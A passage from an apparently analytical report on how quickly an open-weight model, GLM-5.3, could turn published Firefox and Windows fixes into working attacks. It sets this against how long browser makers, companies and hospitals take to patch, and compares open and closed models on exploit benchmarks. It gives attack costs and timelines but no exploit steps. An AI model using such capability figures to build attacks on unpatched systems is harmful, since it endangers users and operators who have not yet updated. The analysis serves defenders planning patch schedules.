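In other respects Epoch AI's task was easier. Its model could choose among all the fixes waiting for the next release and needed only one route that worked, while Xiao and colleagues counted success for each fix. If a model can use 44% of fixes, as Mythos Preview did, and successes are independent, the chance that at least one of three waiting fixes is usable is

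$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{8}{18}\right)^3 \approx 83\%,$$

and with five waiting fixes it is 95%. GLM-5.3 could have a lower success rate per fix than Mythos Preview and still succeed on every release.

The six successes were also not fully independent, because every attack escaped the sandbox through an unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 found itself, apparently the same one each time. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. Without that flaw, some or all of the six attacks might have failed.

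The two tests cannot give an uplift lag between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, because that would require both models to attempt the same fixes under the same limits. They do show that an open-weight model passed the threshold that matters for this harm by building a usable attack before users could get the update.

### The race for each fix

For a single fix, both sides start on the day it becomes public. The attacker needs $b$ days to build an attack. The fix reaches users after $g$ days. In the notation for slack, the warning date is the day of publication, the window is $b$ and the protection time is $g$, so

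$$\text{slack} = b - g.$$

Xiao and colleagues report the patching times. For the Firefox fixes they studied, the median gap between the public fix and the release that contained it was 19 days. By June, Mozilla was releasing its small updates between major versions roughly weekly instead of monthly, so a fix that just misses one update now waits about seven days. Companies that use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, get an update to 90% of their devices in seven days and force a restart on day 11. Other businesses typically take many weeks or months. The table's assumed times are 60 days for a slow operator, 30 days for an attacker working without AI, and 2 days (the slow end of Epoch AI's range) for GLM-5.3.

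| Defender | Days until the fix is in place | Slack against an attacker who needs 30 days | Slack against an attacker who needs 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, weekly updates, longest wait | 7 | +23 | −5 |
| Firefox, median gap in Anthropic's study | 19 | +11 | −17 |
| Windows devices on Autopatch | 11 | +19 | −9 |
| Slow operator | 60 | −30 | −58 |

Careful companies usually finished in time against an attacker without AI and slow ones did not, but all of them finish late against an attacker using GLM-5.3. Mozilla's move to weekly updates cut its worst-case shortfall from 17 days to 5, but it would have to ship fixes within a day or two of publishing them to finish in time.

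The last column makes several assumptions in the attacker's favour. Nobody has published a test of GLM-5.3 on the Windows fixes, and only Mythos Preview succeeded on them, so the 2-day figure for Windows is a guess. Even the strongest model could not build an attack from every fix. An attacker with a working attack still needs time to find victims, reach them and avoid detection. The Firefox figures stop at the release, although the update takes effect only when the user restarts the browser.

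Epoch AI's six attacks cost about $6,000 in total, enough to have a working attack on each successive version of Firefox for almost six weeks. At best, each attack would have been ready half a day to two days into the weekly cycle, leaving up to five or six days to use it.

Finding and fixing more flaws gives attackers more public fixes to study. The 423 fixes in April made Firefox safer for people who updated, but attackers could study each one for ways to attack people who had not. Epoch AI therefore advises developers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and to avoid publishing several fixes at once when an attacker could combine the flaws.

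### The browser maker's slack

The race for each fix shows whether the present system works, but the longer calculation is needed to determine whether Mozilla had time to change that system before an open model arrived.

GLM-5.3's weights became available on about 28 August. This is the date $D$ for a skilled criminal, since the attack cost only about $1,000 and needed no additional tools. Epoch AI demonstrated the ability two months later, but a criminal could have tried the attack on the first day. Mozilla's warning date is 24 February, when it released Firefox 148 with the 22 fixes that Opus 4.6 had led to, so its window was about 185 days.

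Mozilla had no defence against the attack that Epoch AI demonstrated until 27 October, when it closed the sandbox flaw. That was 245 days after the warning, so the slack is 185 − 245 = −60 days. This is a best case for Mozilla, because GLM-5.3 or a later model may find another way out of the sandbox. Without Z.ai's two-week delay, the shortfall would have been 74 days.

The warning date could arguably be later, because finding flaws and turning fixes into attacks are different abilities, and Anthropic published its test of the second only on 8 June. Using that date makes the window 81 days and the protection time 141, but the slack is still −60. When the defence's completion date is known, moving the warning date changes how much time the defender had but doesn't change how late the defence was.

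The attacker's date affects the result much more. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, and Opus 4.6 turned one of the 18 Firefox fixes into a working attack on the JavaScript engine. If GLM-5.2 could have done the same and also escaped the sandbox, a patient criminal was ready on 16 June and Mozilla's slack was −133 days. Nobody has published a test of this, so −60 days is the better estimate, though the true figure could be worse.

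Mozilla was among the best-prepared defenders. It had early access to Mythos Preview, its own software for running the model, and staff who worked long hours for months. Much of the preparation worked. When Mozilla read the logs of models that had failed to escape the sandbox, it saw many attempts at a route it had closed in an earlier redesign. Hardening the browser's design had stopped a whole class of attacks, including some Mozilla had never seen, and finding individual flaws faster would not have done that.

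### An operator that updates slowly

Hospitals and factories depend on other people's fixes and usually hear of new dangers later. In April, their operators might have doubted Anthropic's claims about its own model. Mozilla's account on 21 April was better evidence because Mozilla had fixed the flaws. For managers who don't follow browser security, the Five Eyes warning of 22 June is a more realistic date for learning of the danger.

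From 22 June to 28 August is 67 days. Suppose the operator starts on the day of the warning, and its defence is to install every outstanding update and isolate whatever it cannot update. "Many weeks or months" could mean eight weeks or four months:

| | Takes eight weeks | Takes four months | Takes four months, acts on Mozilla's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning date | 22 June | 22 June | 21 April |
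| Window | 67 days | 67 days | 129 days |
| Protection time | 56 days | 122 days | 122 days |
| Slack | +11 days | −55 days | +7 days |

With two more months of warning, a defence that would have been late is ready just in time. But a single round of updates protects the operator only until the next fix, and Microsoft publishes a batch every month. After catching up, an operator that still takes 60 days per update is again 58 days behind an attacker with GLM-5.3, as in the last row of the earlier table.

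Some operators can't patch much faster. Xiao and colleagues mention industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, which often have fixed maintenance dates, firmware that only the manufacturer can change, or a duty to stay running. Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's article on open-weight safety, says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew does. Hospitals can still block other steps of an attack, for example by cutting old devices off from the internet. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* passed on a proposal to filter malicious traffic in front of systems that still lack the fix.

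Slow operators often save time by installing only the updates most likely to matter, which is now riskier. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to attract attacks. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 and built a complete attack from one rated unlikely. Those ratings reflect how hard a flaw is for human researchers to exploit, so an operator that relies on them leaves itself open to attackers with a strong model.

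Calculations for operators are less certain than Mozilla's, because it is harder to establish when an open model threatens a particular device. Epoch AI tested Firefox, but according to Kumari, Anthropic's researchers working with GLM-5.3 also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in network device software. This suggests that 28 August is a reasonable date for many kinds of equipment, though the researchers ran the tests on their own systems.

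### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

By early December 2026 the lag depended on the task. On the benchmark of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). If the attempts were independent, the difference could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3's match on the benchmark came between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, or about six and a half months after mid-February, when Cloutier and colleagues assume Mythos Preview's training ended.

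Other results are less favourable to GLM-5.3. On Anthropic's internal benchmark, it gained full control of the target program in only 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, though GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had solved none. Epoch AI's index puts it at the level of closed models from before April. In Irregular's multi-stage attacks, it was far behind GPT-6 Astra, although Astra is newer and presumably stronger than Mythos Preview. The evidence supports a match at building single attacks on browsers, but not at running a long operation without help.

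Other open models have weaker claims. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a CAISI assessment but stayed far behind the top American models.

A DeepSeek model did better in early November. the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports two tests by the evaluation company Vals on simulated company networks. The open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and OpenAI's best restricted cyber model completed 81%. Each attack cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. But the models followed multi-step instructions, which takes less planning than Irregular's scenarios, and Vals did not compare DeepSeek with Mythos Preview.

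While open models approached the April frontier, closed developers moved further ahead. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, four times the share that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel and 81 Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. Seven months of work with Mythos Preview and other models had missed the Firefox flaws. Independent checks of these results were still limited.

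The same calculation starts again for Mozilla with the new model. The warning date is 5 November or a little earlier, because its security team already had access. If open models again take four to seven months, an equivalent will arrive between March and June 2027. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with little money, which could bring the warning and the tool to slow operators more quickly than in 2026.

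### Attacks on record

There is little public evidence that criminals have attacked real targets with an open-weight model. The closest case is still the automated attack on Taiwan's government with open-source AI agents. Other reports describe interest and opportunity. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint, who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. These discussions show that people want to use the model, but they may come from people who never manage to.

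Fast attacks, such as those on the PHP flaws, do not settle the question either. We would expect someone using a model like GLM-5.3 to attack quickly, but skilled people can also do so without one, as in 2023, when they took about two weeks to produce a public attack on a flaw in Citrix's network products.

Nobody can monitor downloaded copies of open models, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that criminals are not using them. An operator that waits for a confirmed case before changing its update schedule will change it only after attackers are ready.
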